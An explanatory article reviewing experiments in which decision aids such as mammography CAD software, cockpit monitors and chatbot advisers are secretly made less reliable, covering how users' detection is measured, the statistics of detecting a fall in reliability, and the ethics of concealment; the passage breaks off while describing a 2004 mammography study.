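# Experiments with covertly degraded decision aids and whether users notice

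## How an aid is secretly made worse and how noticing is measured

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a cue, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, a cockpit alert, and a chatbot that someone consults about a physics question. Most decision aids are right most of the time, but they can get worse without any announcement. Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have secretly made aids worse in experiments to find out whether users notice and what harm it does them if they don't.

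Suppose someone inspects phone screens for scratches with the help of an automatic detector. During training, the detector is right on nine screens out of ten. Its accuracy then drops to eight out of ten and stays there. The inspector gets no warning and sees only a few more mistakes scattered among correct verdicts. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how 60 people handled tasks like this. Each participant had a "Failure" button to press when they thought the detector had got worse. Based on the fitted curves, a typical participant facing a drop of this size has roughly a one in seven chance of having pressed the button after 20 screens, and a better than nine in ten chance after 100.

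An aid's reliability is the share of cases on which it is right. Covert degradation means lowering that share without telling users, either by altering the aid's output or by picking cases on which it fails. A single figure doesn't show which kind of mistake the aid makes. The scratch detector can lose ten points by missing scratches or by flagging clean screens, and the user has different work to do in each case. Medicine therefore uses two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true targets, such as cancers, that the aid catches, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it correctly leaves alone. Both can be measured for people as well as for aids.

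*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulated flying, describes two kinds of error that users of a faulty aid make. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and an error of commission is doing something wrong because the aid recommended it. Automation bias is the tendency behind both: giving an aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Someone who checks less carefully when a very good aid has found no problem may be saving effort, and will occasionally miss something as a result. To call the miss a bias, an experimenter has to show that better evidence was available. Skitka did so by telling students that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not.

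### Planted errors, lasting falls and chosen cases

Skitka's experiment used planted errors, single wrong cues or recommendations that the experimenter deliberately inserts. Half of the 80 students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six, spread over the session. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one.

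This is a good test of whether a person follows a wrong cue, but not of whether they notice that the aid has changed, because the aid was about as good in the last minutes as in the first. Rejecting a wrong cue also doesn't prove that a person can tell good advice from bad. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 244 people made 24 judgments about art and got misleading advice on five of them. Those who best resisted the misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was correct. Some of them were probably resisting all the advice, so a planted-error study should report how people do both when the advice is wrong and when it is right.

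To test whether users notice a change, an experiment can lower the aid's reliability partway through the session and keep it lower. In the ship-classification experiments of *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, one group started with an aid that was right 90% of the time and another with an aid that was right 60% of the time. After 40 decisions, both groups got an aid that was right 75% of the time for the next 80 decisions, and nobody told them about the change. Since both groups then had equally reliable aids, any remaining difference in how they treated them came from what they had learned earlier.

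The price of this design is that no single error is informative. An aid at 90% and an aid at 75% both make mistakes, and only a run of cases separates them. Time is a nuisance too, since people tire, and they also get better at the task. A study of this kind therefore wants a comparison group whose aid never changes, and a later experiment in the ship series had one, at a constant 75%. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, by contrast, every participant worked 50 trials alone, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Whatever happened in those 200 trials mixes the effect of a worse aid with the sheer length of the session. (The study was after genetic differences between people, for which this does less harm.)

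An experimenter can also leave the aid's output unaltered and select cases that it gets wrong. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, did this with X-rays on which a commercial program for computer-aided detection (CAD) had failed. These are real errors that follow the software's own pattern, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent one. But cases the program gets wrong may also be hard for people. Such a set also amounts to a fall in reliability only for users who have seen the aid perform better, since newcomers would just see a poor aid.

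### Four things that pass for noticing

When an aid gets worse, a user might reject one wrong cue, think less of the aid, rely on it less, or say that something has changed. Researchers have treated each of these as a sign that people can tell good help from bad, but these measures often give different results.

A user who happens to know the answer can reject a wrong cue without forming any opinion of the aid. Recent research on people working with AI relies heavily on whether users reject wrong cues, and on related measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that scored whether people accepted correct advice and refused incorrect advice. Most of the experiments scored each decision separately, with little attention to how a user's habits develop over time.

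Perceived reliability is the user's estimate of how often the aid is right, while trust is the broader attitude toward it. Researchers measure both by asking users. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people rated the statement "I can trust the automated system" after every ten of 300 trials, while the aid's reliability changed in ten-point steps. These ratings can be plotted against the aid's true reliability, but asking thirty times also prompts people to think about trust. A low estimate of reliability may have little effect on behavior. Skitka's aid announced 94% of events, and the students estimated about 81%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

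Reliance is how closely a user's decisions follow the aid, regardless of what the user says about it. It is the measure most directly related to the harm a fault causes, but it is hard to tell from reliance whether users have noticed the fault. People also rely on an aid less once they get better at the task, and they keep relying on an aid they distrust when they have no better alternative.

The remaining method is to have people report a change, as the "Failure" button does. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 people watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. They pressed a button when they noticed a change in how often the arm chose the correct bin, and again once they felt sure of the new rate. The two presses separately record when people notice a change and when they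 think they know its size. Participants tended to respond before they had seen enough to justify any confidence.

Both the robot study and the scratch study included runs with no change. Such runs are necessary because people report changes that did not happen, and the rate of correct reports means little without the rate of false ones. In Tan and colleagues' curves, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 screens when the detector had stayed at 75%, and about a 9% chance when it had stayed at 90%. These participants were also told to watch for a decline. Ordinary users have work to do and no such instruction, so detection rates from button-pressing experiments probably overstate how often they would notice.

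Users may rate an aid as unreliable and still follow its advice, so ratings and behaviour can give different results as measures of noticing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave one group a chatbot adviser that argued for the wrong answer in four consecutive conversations. Participants had outcome feedback, which means that they learned the right answer after each decision. After a fifth conversation, they rated the adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and 5.6 out of 7 for how often it had said incorrect things, which suggests that they had noticed its errors. Yet 61% of them had switched to its answer in that fifth conversation. The question was one that participants had been unsure of, but 61% is still more than the roughly 40% that the researchers estimated would have switched by chance. Because the ratings came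 after the fifth conversation, they may not match what participants thought going into it.

### Why some people must work without the aid

If users of a faulty aid miss half the targets, the aid may have misled them, or the targets may have been hard to see. Researchers can't tell which from the users' scores alone, so they need a control group that judges the same cases without the aid.

Skitka's other 40 students worked without the aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events at which it stayed silent, while those without it missed 0.18. The events were therefore easy to notice, and students overlooked them because they had an aid. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and those without it to 83.68, so the aid improved overall accuracy even though it caused a new kind of mistake.

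*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included an unaided condition, which was needed to measure both the benefit of correct alerts and the harm of incorrect ones. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike and all errors were equally serious, alerts with these effects would do more harm than good only if they were wrong more than about 40% of the time.

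An easier control is to ask each person for an answer before showing the advice. Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment with 258 people shows why this helps. On the cases with misleading advice, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Most of that difference came from the difficulty of the questions rather than from how easily people were misled, since average accuracy was already only 47% before they saw the advice and was 46% afterwards.

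Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect a first answer in this way. But a person who must answer first has already searched the case unaided, so the method will tend to hide errors of omission that come from not looking properly. A separate unaided group avoids this problem if people are assigned to the groups at random. Alberdi and colleagues could not do this because they added their unaided readers only after the aided readers had done surprisingly badly.

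### Concealment, consent and debriefing

If experimenters announce that the aid is about to get worse, they measure how people respond to the announcement rather than whether they notice the change. Users who expect more misses may also search harder or flag more cases on slight evidence. For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues disguised their set of X-rays as one more batch from an earlier trial. Experimenters usually compromise by giving a true but vague warning that doesn't reveal the change. Participants in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* were told that their aid was "not always accurate", and those in the genotype study were told that theirs was highly but not perfectly reliable.

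Keeping quiet about a change is different from saying something false, and researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. In a draft essay, *The AI that wasn’t*, Collins (2025) notes that experimental economists effectively ban false statements to participants, while psychologists and researchers on human-computer interaction have no such rule. In one of his examples, researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate when it scored 66.5% on the test cases. In another, they used prepared answers with a 75% success rate instead of an AI. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review also used a simulated AI. The economists' objection is largely practical. People who suspect a trick behave differently, and people who have fallen for one carry their suspicion into the next experiment. The objection is especially strong for experiments on decision aids because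 they often measure trust.

Ethics boards allow researchers to conceal information from participants under certain conditions. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires that the study carry no more than minimal risk, that its expected value justify the deception, that no honest method would work, and that researchers hide nothing that would affect a person's willingness to take part. Studies that covertly degrade an aid usually have a good case for meeting these conditions. Researchers can't test whether participants notice a fault after telling them about it, and the risk is small so long as the study uses archived X-rays or a simulated aircraft.

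Consent is more awkward because agreeing to be deceived puts people on their guard. US federal rules exempt some harmless experiments, such as puzzles and online games, from full review. If an experiment deceives participants about its nature or purpose, the exemption holds only if they agree beforehand to be unaware or misled, according to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, defends the exemption in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) on the ground that the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy. The consent form used by Jones and colleagues disclosed that the study involved some deception, and their instructions added that the adviser might not always be correct. Participants warned this way are, if anything, more watchful than ordinary users, so a fault they miss would probably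 get past others too.

Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024) asks researchers to debrief participants about any deception as early as is feasible, by the end of data collection at the latest, and to let them withdraw their data. Waiting until data collection ends is useful when participants know one another, as students in one department do, because someone who has heard about the fault can tip off the next person. Jones and colleagues explained at the end of the session that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for preset answers, some of them incorrect. They also gave each participant the full list of questions with the right answers.

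## How many cases it takes to tell that an aid has got worse

A fair test compares users with a perfect observer, who remembers every case, makes no arithmetic mistakes and knows what kind of fault to look for. If even this observer could not spot a fault within five cases, it would be unfair to blame users for missing it by then.

The method for working out how quickly such an observer could detect the decline comes from the Second World War. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, recounts how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing a fixed number of paired rounds, perhaps 1,000. A Navy captain objected that this was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which design was better. The problem reached the statistician Abraham Wald. The solution was to weigh the evidence after every round and stop as soon as there was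 enough, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose an aid is either still right 90% of the time or has dropped to 70%, and an observer learns after each case whether it was right. The worse aid makes errors three times as often (30% against 10%), so each error triples the odds that the aid has got worse. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by 70/90, or about 0.78. Starting from even odds, three errors in a row bring them to 27 to 1, but one error followed by five correct answers leaves them slightly below even.

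The observer raises the alarm when the odds reach 20 to 1. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) explain in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that, if the aid has not changed, this rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 in 20, however long the observer watches.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the evidence can be treated as a distance to cover. The distance is ln 20, or about 3.0. The average distance covered per case is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new reliability and the old one. If the old reliability is p and the new one is q, the divergence is

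D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a fall from 90% to 70%, D is about 0.154, and 3.0 divided by 0.154 gives about 20 cases. A fall to 50% takes about 6 cases to detect, and a fall to 30% takes about 3. In one experiment in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants experienced these three falls for 40 cases each, which would usually be enough for a perfect observer to detect even the smallest.

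These figures are lower limits. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no method with the same limit on false alarms can average fewer cases if it is certain to catch the fall eventually. (Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no equally accurate test needs fewer observations on average than the version of this test that can also end in a finding of no change.) The true average is a little higher because the odds usually overshoot 20. With a fall to 30%, two errors in a row already take the odds to 49 to 1, and the average is nearer four cases than three.

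The people who inspected phone screens for Tan and colleagues did well by this standard, though they were watching for a decline. A perfect observer would need about 67 screens on average to detect the fall in their detector's performance from 90% to 80%, and a typical participant would very probably have reported it within 100.

### When the size or date of the fall is unknown

The perfect observer knows the aid's old reliability, its new reliability and the point from which to start counting, but ordinary users rarely know any of these.

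An observer who expects the wrong size of fall can take much longer to notice it. If the observer is watching for a fall from 90% to 50% and the aid drops only to 70%, the alarm takes about 42 cases rather than 20. If it drops only to 80%, the observer will probably never raise the alarm, because every correct answer counts heavily against a fall to 50% and the evidence on average favours no fall. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) shows more generally that Wald's test can take longer on average than a test with a fixed number of cases when the true rate is far enough from both assumed rates. An observer can guard against this by considering many possible new levels at once, but Agrawal and colleagues show that the number of extra cases this requires grows as the new level gets closer to the old one.

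A good track record also slows detection. After 40 cases at 90%, an observer who has kept count from the start will typically hold odds of about 100 to 1 against a fall to 70%. If the aid then gets worse, canceling that evidence takes about 30 cases, so the alarm comes after about 50 cases instead of 20. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, treat finding a change at an unknown time as a separate problem, called changepoint detection. A standard remedy is to restart the count whenever the evidence favors an unchanged aid. But anyone who restarts indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, and making false alarms rarer delays real ones.

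Bartroff and Tartakovsky also note that the proof that Wald's test is the fastest assumes that cases are independent. But real aids often fail in clusters. If a dirty lens causes six errors in a row, an observer who counts them as six separate pieces of evidence will be far too sure that the aid has got permanently worse.

### Agreement in place of feedback

Many users don't learn the right answer, or learn it months later, so they can see only whether the aid agrees with them. In a two-choice task, a user and an aid agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right with probability a, the aid is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) uses this formula.

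For a user who is right 70% of the time, a fall in the aid's reliability from 90% to 70% lowers the user's agreement with the aid only from 66% to 58%. Detecting that drop without feedback takes about 217 cases, eleven times as many as with feedback. The table gives the same calculation for larger falls and for a more skilled user.

| Fall in the aid's reliability | Cases needed with outcome feedback | Agreement only, user right 90% of the time | Agreement only, user right 70% of the time |
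|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 30% | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% to 50% | 6 | 11 | 55 |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 41 | 217 |

When there are two options, a user who is right only half the time agrees with the aid on half the cases, however accurate the aid is, and so can't detect a fall in its accuracy from how often they agree. The people who most need an aid are therefore the least able to check it this way. Checking is easier with more options, because two wrong answers no longer have to match. With six options and wrong answers spread evenly among them, the number of cases needed drops from 217 to about 88.

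The assumption of independent errors matters more here than it did with feedback. If the user and the aid get the same hard cases wrong, they will agree on wrong answers, and the user will take their agreement as a sign that the aid is working well. In the extreme case, an aid whose accuracy has fallen to 70% makes its errors on exactly the cases that the user gets wrong. The two then agree every time, and the aid seems to the user to have become perfect when it has actually got worse.

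Users who know when they are guessing can detect a worse aid in fewer cases than if they just counted agreements. If a user is right 90% of the time on half the cases and guesses on the rest, for an average of 70%, ignoring the guesses cuts the number of cases needed to detect the aid's fall to 70% from 217 to about 82. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this, giving more weight to agreement and disagreement when they feel sure of their own answer. In an example from their 2018 draft, someone who is 80% sure of an answer should give an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of being right on that case, whereas someone who just counts agreements would treat the adviser as wrong.

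### Can people learn from agreement alone?

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in three experiments with computer-controlled advisers that had human faces and voices. In the first, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard one adviser's opinion, and could then change their answer. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and each appeared 100 times. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

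Participants rated the more accurate advisers higher and followed them more. The lack of feedback made no statistically reliable difference, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. In the group without feedback, the more accurate advisers had reliably more influence, but their higher ratings could have been due to chance.

The yardstick predicts a weak effect. Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter that follows up this work, calculates that advisers who are right 80% and 60% of the time would agree with a typical participant on 62.6% and 54.2% of cases, respectively. To tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1 from agreement alone, a participant would need more than 200 encounters with an adviser, twice as many as participants had.

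In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with participants separately from how accurate they were. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants on 80% of cases, because it tended to share their mistakes, while another was right 80% of the time but agreed on only 60% of cases. Without feedback, participants gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far participants moved toward the advice, perhaps because accurate advisers agreed more often when participants were right and therefore more confident. Agreement also raised ratings among participants who received feedback, even though they had evidence that the agreeable advisers were no more accurate.

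The third experiment tested the role of confidence. Its three advisers were each right 70% of the time and each agreed with participants on about 58% of cases. One adviser agreed with participants' correct answers more often when they were confident, another did so more often when they were unsure, and the third agreed equally often either way. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who backed their confident answers, although its lead was statistically reliable only over the adviser whose agreement didn't vary with confidence. With feedback, the same adviser got the lowest ratings. This fits the idea that people use their own confidence as a stand-in for feedback. It also suggests that doing so can lead them to think highly of an adviser who adds little because it confirms what they already feel sure of.

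None of these advisers got worse during a session. Participants could compare several of them side by side, while the user of a single failing aid has to compare it with a memory of how it used to perform. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people attend to agreement than that they would notice it falling. In Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations, agents learned without feedback whom to trust. Those whose own judgments were poor trusted good and bad partners more equally, as the agreement formula implies.

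People seem to judge software in the same way. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), online participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, with help from a machine-learning model. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about, and the model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants did not learn how accurate the model was. The level of agreement in those cases significantly affected how much they relied on the model in the next ten. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and from then on their reliance depended mostly on that figure rather than on the earlier agreement.

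### When the targets are rare

Only scans of people with cancer can show that an aid has started to miss more cancers. A perfect observer would need about 10 or 11 confirmed cancers to detect a fall in a mammography aid's sensitivity from 70% to 33%, a large drop of the kind at issue in the London mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that screening in England found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024/25, so finding 10 or 11 would mean screening about 1,100 to 1,200 women.

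A fall in specificity is much easier to detect than a fall in sensitivity because nearly everyone screened is healthy. If specificity falls from 90% to 70%, an observer who knows which women are healthy needs to see about 20 of them to detect it. Detecting the same fall in sensitivity takes about 20 cancers, which means screening nearly 2,200 women. Experimenters can reduce the number of cases needed by including a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. If one in three X-rays shows cancer, about 30 cases contain 10 or 11 cancers.

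These figures assume that the observer soon learns about every cancer, including those the aid missed. But when a reader overlooks a cancer because the aid did not mark it, the reader records a normal result and the aid's failure is not counted. The confirmed cancers then over-represent those the aid caught, which makes it look better than it is. Some of the missed cancers are found later. According to *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments*, a UK government leaflet, about 3 in 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment, three years later. Most of these cancers develop after the screening, and the readers may have missed only a small number of them.

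## Rare failures of a trusted monitoring system

When an automatic monitor in a cockpit or control room fails to announce a fault, the evidence is on the instruments, but an operator who isn't looking at them won't learn that the monitor failed. The unrecorded missed cancer poses a similar problem. How soon people detect a drop in reliability therefore depends on how many cases they check. A perfect observer has to check about 20 cases to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, so if they check only one case in ten, at random, about 200 will occur before they detect it.

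### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while the computer detected system malfunctions. The computer missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

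After about 20 minutes, people with a steady monitor were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose monitor kept changing. The researchers attributed this to complacency, which is, roughly, checking an automatic system too little because it seems dependable. Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, found the same difference among 24 non-pilots doing the same three jobs.

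People caught more malfunctions with a monitor whose reliability regularly dropped than with a steady one, likely because the runs of failures kept them from settling into a habit of rarely checking. This is part of the case for training people with deliberate failures. High reliability alone probably doesn't explain why people did worse with steady monitors, since some of those were consistently poor. The researchers counted only the malfunctions that people caught, so the result doesn't show whether anyone noticed the changes in reliability.

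When system monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the monitor was. The failures were therefore easy to see, and people with three tasks missed them because they were attending to the other two.

### A single failure

A reliable monitor may fail only once in a long period of work, so its user can't learn from repeated failures. Molloy and Parasuraman studied this case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants worked for 30 minutes, during which the automation failed once. Some had a simple task, some had only a complex task, and some had the complex task alongside other tasks. In the simple-task and multi-task conditions, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the complex task caught it equally often early and late.

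Competition from other work can't easily explain the decline on the simple task. People who watch for rare events tend to get worse at it over time even without automation, so some of what looks like complacency is probably this ordinary loss of vigilance.

A more recent experiment, *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), used automation that was even closer to perfect. Its 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. An earlier experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), found a similar gap with displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Its 96 participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often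 as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures when their workload was high. A false alarm directs the user to the mistake, whereas a miss looks the same as normal operation until someone checks.

In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, trust in the system rose among people who overlooked its failures and fell among those who caught them. Both changes were reasonable given what each person had noticed, since someone who overlooks a failure sees only more good performance. But a silent failure can therefore leave users more confident in the system than before, and users who check less as their trust grows will be less likely to catch the next failure.

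People can also be wary without having experienced any failures. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, simulated air traffic control with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. More participants caught the miss when they had been told to expect low reliability at that time than when they had been told to expect high reliability. Their trust in the automation had been rising until then. If the same holds at work, operators will probably watch automation more closely in conditions where they have heard it struggles, such as heavy traffic, but a covert fault comes without such a warning.

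### What the aid cost and what it gained

An aid's failures have to be weighed against its help the rest of the time, and *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) gives figures for both. In its simulated flights, students followed most of an aid's wrong instructions. Over eight flights of just over eight minutes each, they kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds unless they responded. Students varied widely in how far they trusted the aid. According to Skitka's NASA report, 23% of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

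In the averages in the NASA report, people without the aid outperformed those with it only on the events that the aid got wrong. The published abstract omits this qualification.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
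| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The unaided figure for wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other two rows from the total. The unaided students never saw those instructions.)

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the 12 it didn't. If they had used a less reliable aid the same way, the gains and losses would have balanced when the aid was wrong on about one event in five. This estimate is rough, partly because the scoring was lenient on unannounced events, where any response counted as noticing. Students would also probably have checked a much worse aid more often.

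Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of omission (a correlation of −0.35) and commission (−0.44). Distrust may have protected these students, but the cause could also run the other way, since students who checked their gauges would both avoid errors and discover more of the aid's mistakes. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66.

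In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, changing the training, and displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. None of these significantly changed the number of unannounced events that students missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

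### Is it rational to stop checking?

Calling people complacent implies that they should have checked more. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, objected that experimenters had not shown this. Even someone who looks at each instrument exactly as often as they should will miss some events, because they can't look everywhere at once, so a missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, separates complying with an alarm from relying on its silence. When a good alarm is silent, that is evidence that nothing is wrong, and a sensible user will act on it.

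Skitka's figures show how strong this argument can be. There were 78 gauge events in about 4,000 seconds of flight. If nobody had responded to any of them, at least one gauge would have been in the red about 20% of the time. Only four events went unannounced, and these accounted for about 1% of the time. For students who dealt with every announced event, a glance at a random moment was therefore about 20 times less likely to reveal anything new than if no events had been announced.

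Whether such a glance is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Suppose that failures occur at a rate of f per second, that each stays visible for T seconds, and that missing one costs L. Each look costs c, because it takes attention from other work. Someone who looks every s seconds, where s is at least T, catches a share T/s of the failures, so the total cost per second is

c/s + fL(1 − T/s) = fL + (c − fTL)/s

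If fTL is greater than c, looking more often always improves the overall result, so the best policy is to look every T seconds and catch every event. If fTL is less than c, the best policy is never to look. With Skitka's gauges, where fT is about 0.01, looking is worthwhile only if missing an event is more than 100 times as bad as one glance away from other work. The formula also fits the results of Parasuraman and colleagues when monitoring was the only task, since a look then takes almost no attention from anything else.

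Moray's objection also suggests a way to test for complacency, by comparing how often people look with how often they ought to. Bagheri and Jamieson did this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with data from earlier participants. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. (The simpler formula above gives the same answer as long as looking is worthwhile at all.) People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency didn't explain this, because their monitoring became more efficient over time and growing complacency should have made it less so.

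This seriously challenges the 1993 interpretation, though the challenge depends on the costs the model assigns. Participants may have cared more about tracking, or less about malfunctions, than the model assumes. A fixed rate of looking may also be the wrong standard. The idea goes back to the engineer John Senders, who studied how people watch sets of dials. In *Visual sampling processes revisited*, researchers repeated this work with 86 people who watched videos of six moving pointers and pressed a key whenever one crossed a threshold. The results closely resembled his, but people didn't look at regular intervals. Their chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed. Someone who looks rarely but at the right moments may therefore be monitoring well, at least when trouble builds up gradually.

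If people rationally check the automation less in order to do other work better, their other work should improve. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid were no better at tracking than students without it, and they reported putting in as much effort. Bowden and colleagues' participants found the work easier with automation, but they did no better on the tasks they still did manually. Neither result rules out a rational choice, since people may value an easier session.

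People also don't seem to adjust their attention much to each display's reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays and caught about the same share of failures on each. This matches Bagheri and Jamieson's optimal strategy. But if people check two displays equally and both handle the same number of cases, a display wrong 30% of the time will leave about six times as many undetected failures as one wrong 5% of the time.

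Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for a more practical reason. The term implies that the user is at fault, so organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. One possible cause is that the same events are hard for both people and machines. Comparison with Skitka's unaided group rules this out for the simulated flights, but many workplaces have no such comparison.

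Missing a wrong instruction is harder to excuse than missing an unannounced event, because users have to keep searching for unannounced events but know exactly where to look when checking an instruction. In Skitka's experiment, six of the 94 instructions were wrong, or about one in 16, so checking an instruction was roughly six times as likely to reveal an error as a random glance at the gauges.

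Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit alerting system falsely warned professional pilots of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, even though experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

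## Mammogram readers whose aid missed more cancers than before

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine could consult five other indicators, but someone reading a mammogram has only the X-ray, which is often ambiguous, and the marks a program has put on a copy of it. If the program fails to mark a cancer, the reader can discover this only by finding the cancer unaided.

Mammogram readers are radiologists and other trained staff who examine breast X-rays and decide whether to recall women for further tests. In the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, 20 readers used a program that missed about twice the share of cancers it had missed while they were getting to know it, and nobody told them about the change.

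### The earlier trial

The 20 readers knew the program, R2 ImageChecker, from a UK trial that researchers at University College London had run with several hospitals and screening centres. The program prints marks, called "prompts", over areas that might be abnormal. In earlier evaluations, its sensitivity had been around 90%, but it had produced about two prompts per case, many of them false.

The organisers of the trial wanted to know whether less qualified staff with the program could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each case. Fifty readers judged 180 cases twice, once with the prompts and once without, at least a week apart. Sixty of the cases were cancers. Routine screening had caught 40 of these and missed the other 20, which a panel of radiologists later classed as oversights. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity or specificity.

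Alberdi and colleagues applied the methods of reliability engineering to the trial. To calculate how often a reader and the program would both miss a cancer, they needed to know how often readers miss the cancers that the program misses. The trial contained only about 16 such cancers, so they put together a new set with more.

### How they hid the change

The program's developers supplied cases with known diagnoses for the new set, and the researchers made sure that the software version used in the trial had processed them. The program had missed 20 of the 30 cancers the researchers chose. In 11 of these it had put prompts only in the wrong areas, and in nine it had put no prompts. In the trial, it had missed about five cancers in each set of 60 cases, or between 27% and 35% of the cancers.

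The researchers gave the new set 60 cases, like the other three, to pass it off as a fourth instalment of the trial. They included 30 cancers, up from 15 to 25 in the earlier sets, hoping that nobody would notice. They also kept the number of correctly prompted cancers close to the earlier 11 to 13, at ten, so a reader who kept track of the program's successes would have found about as many as usual.

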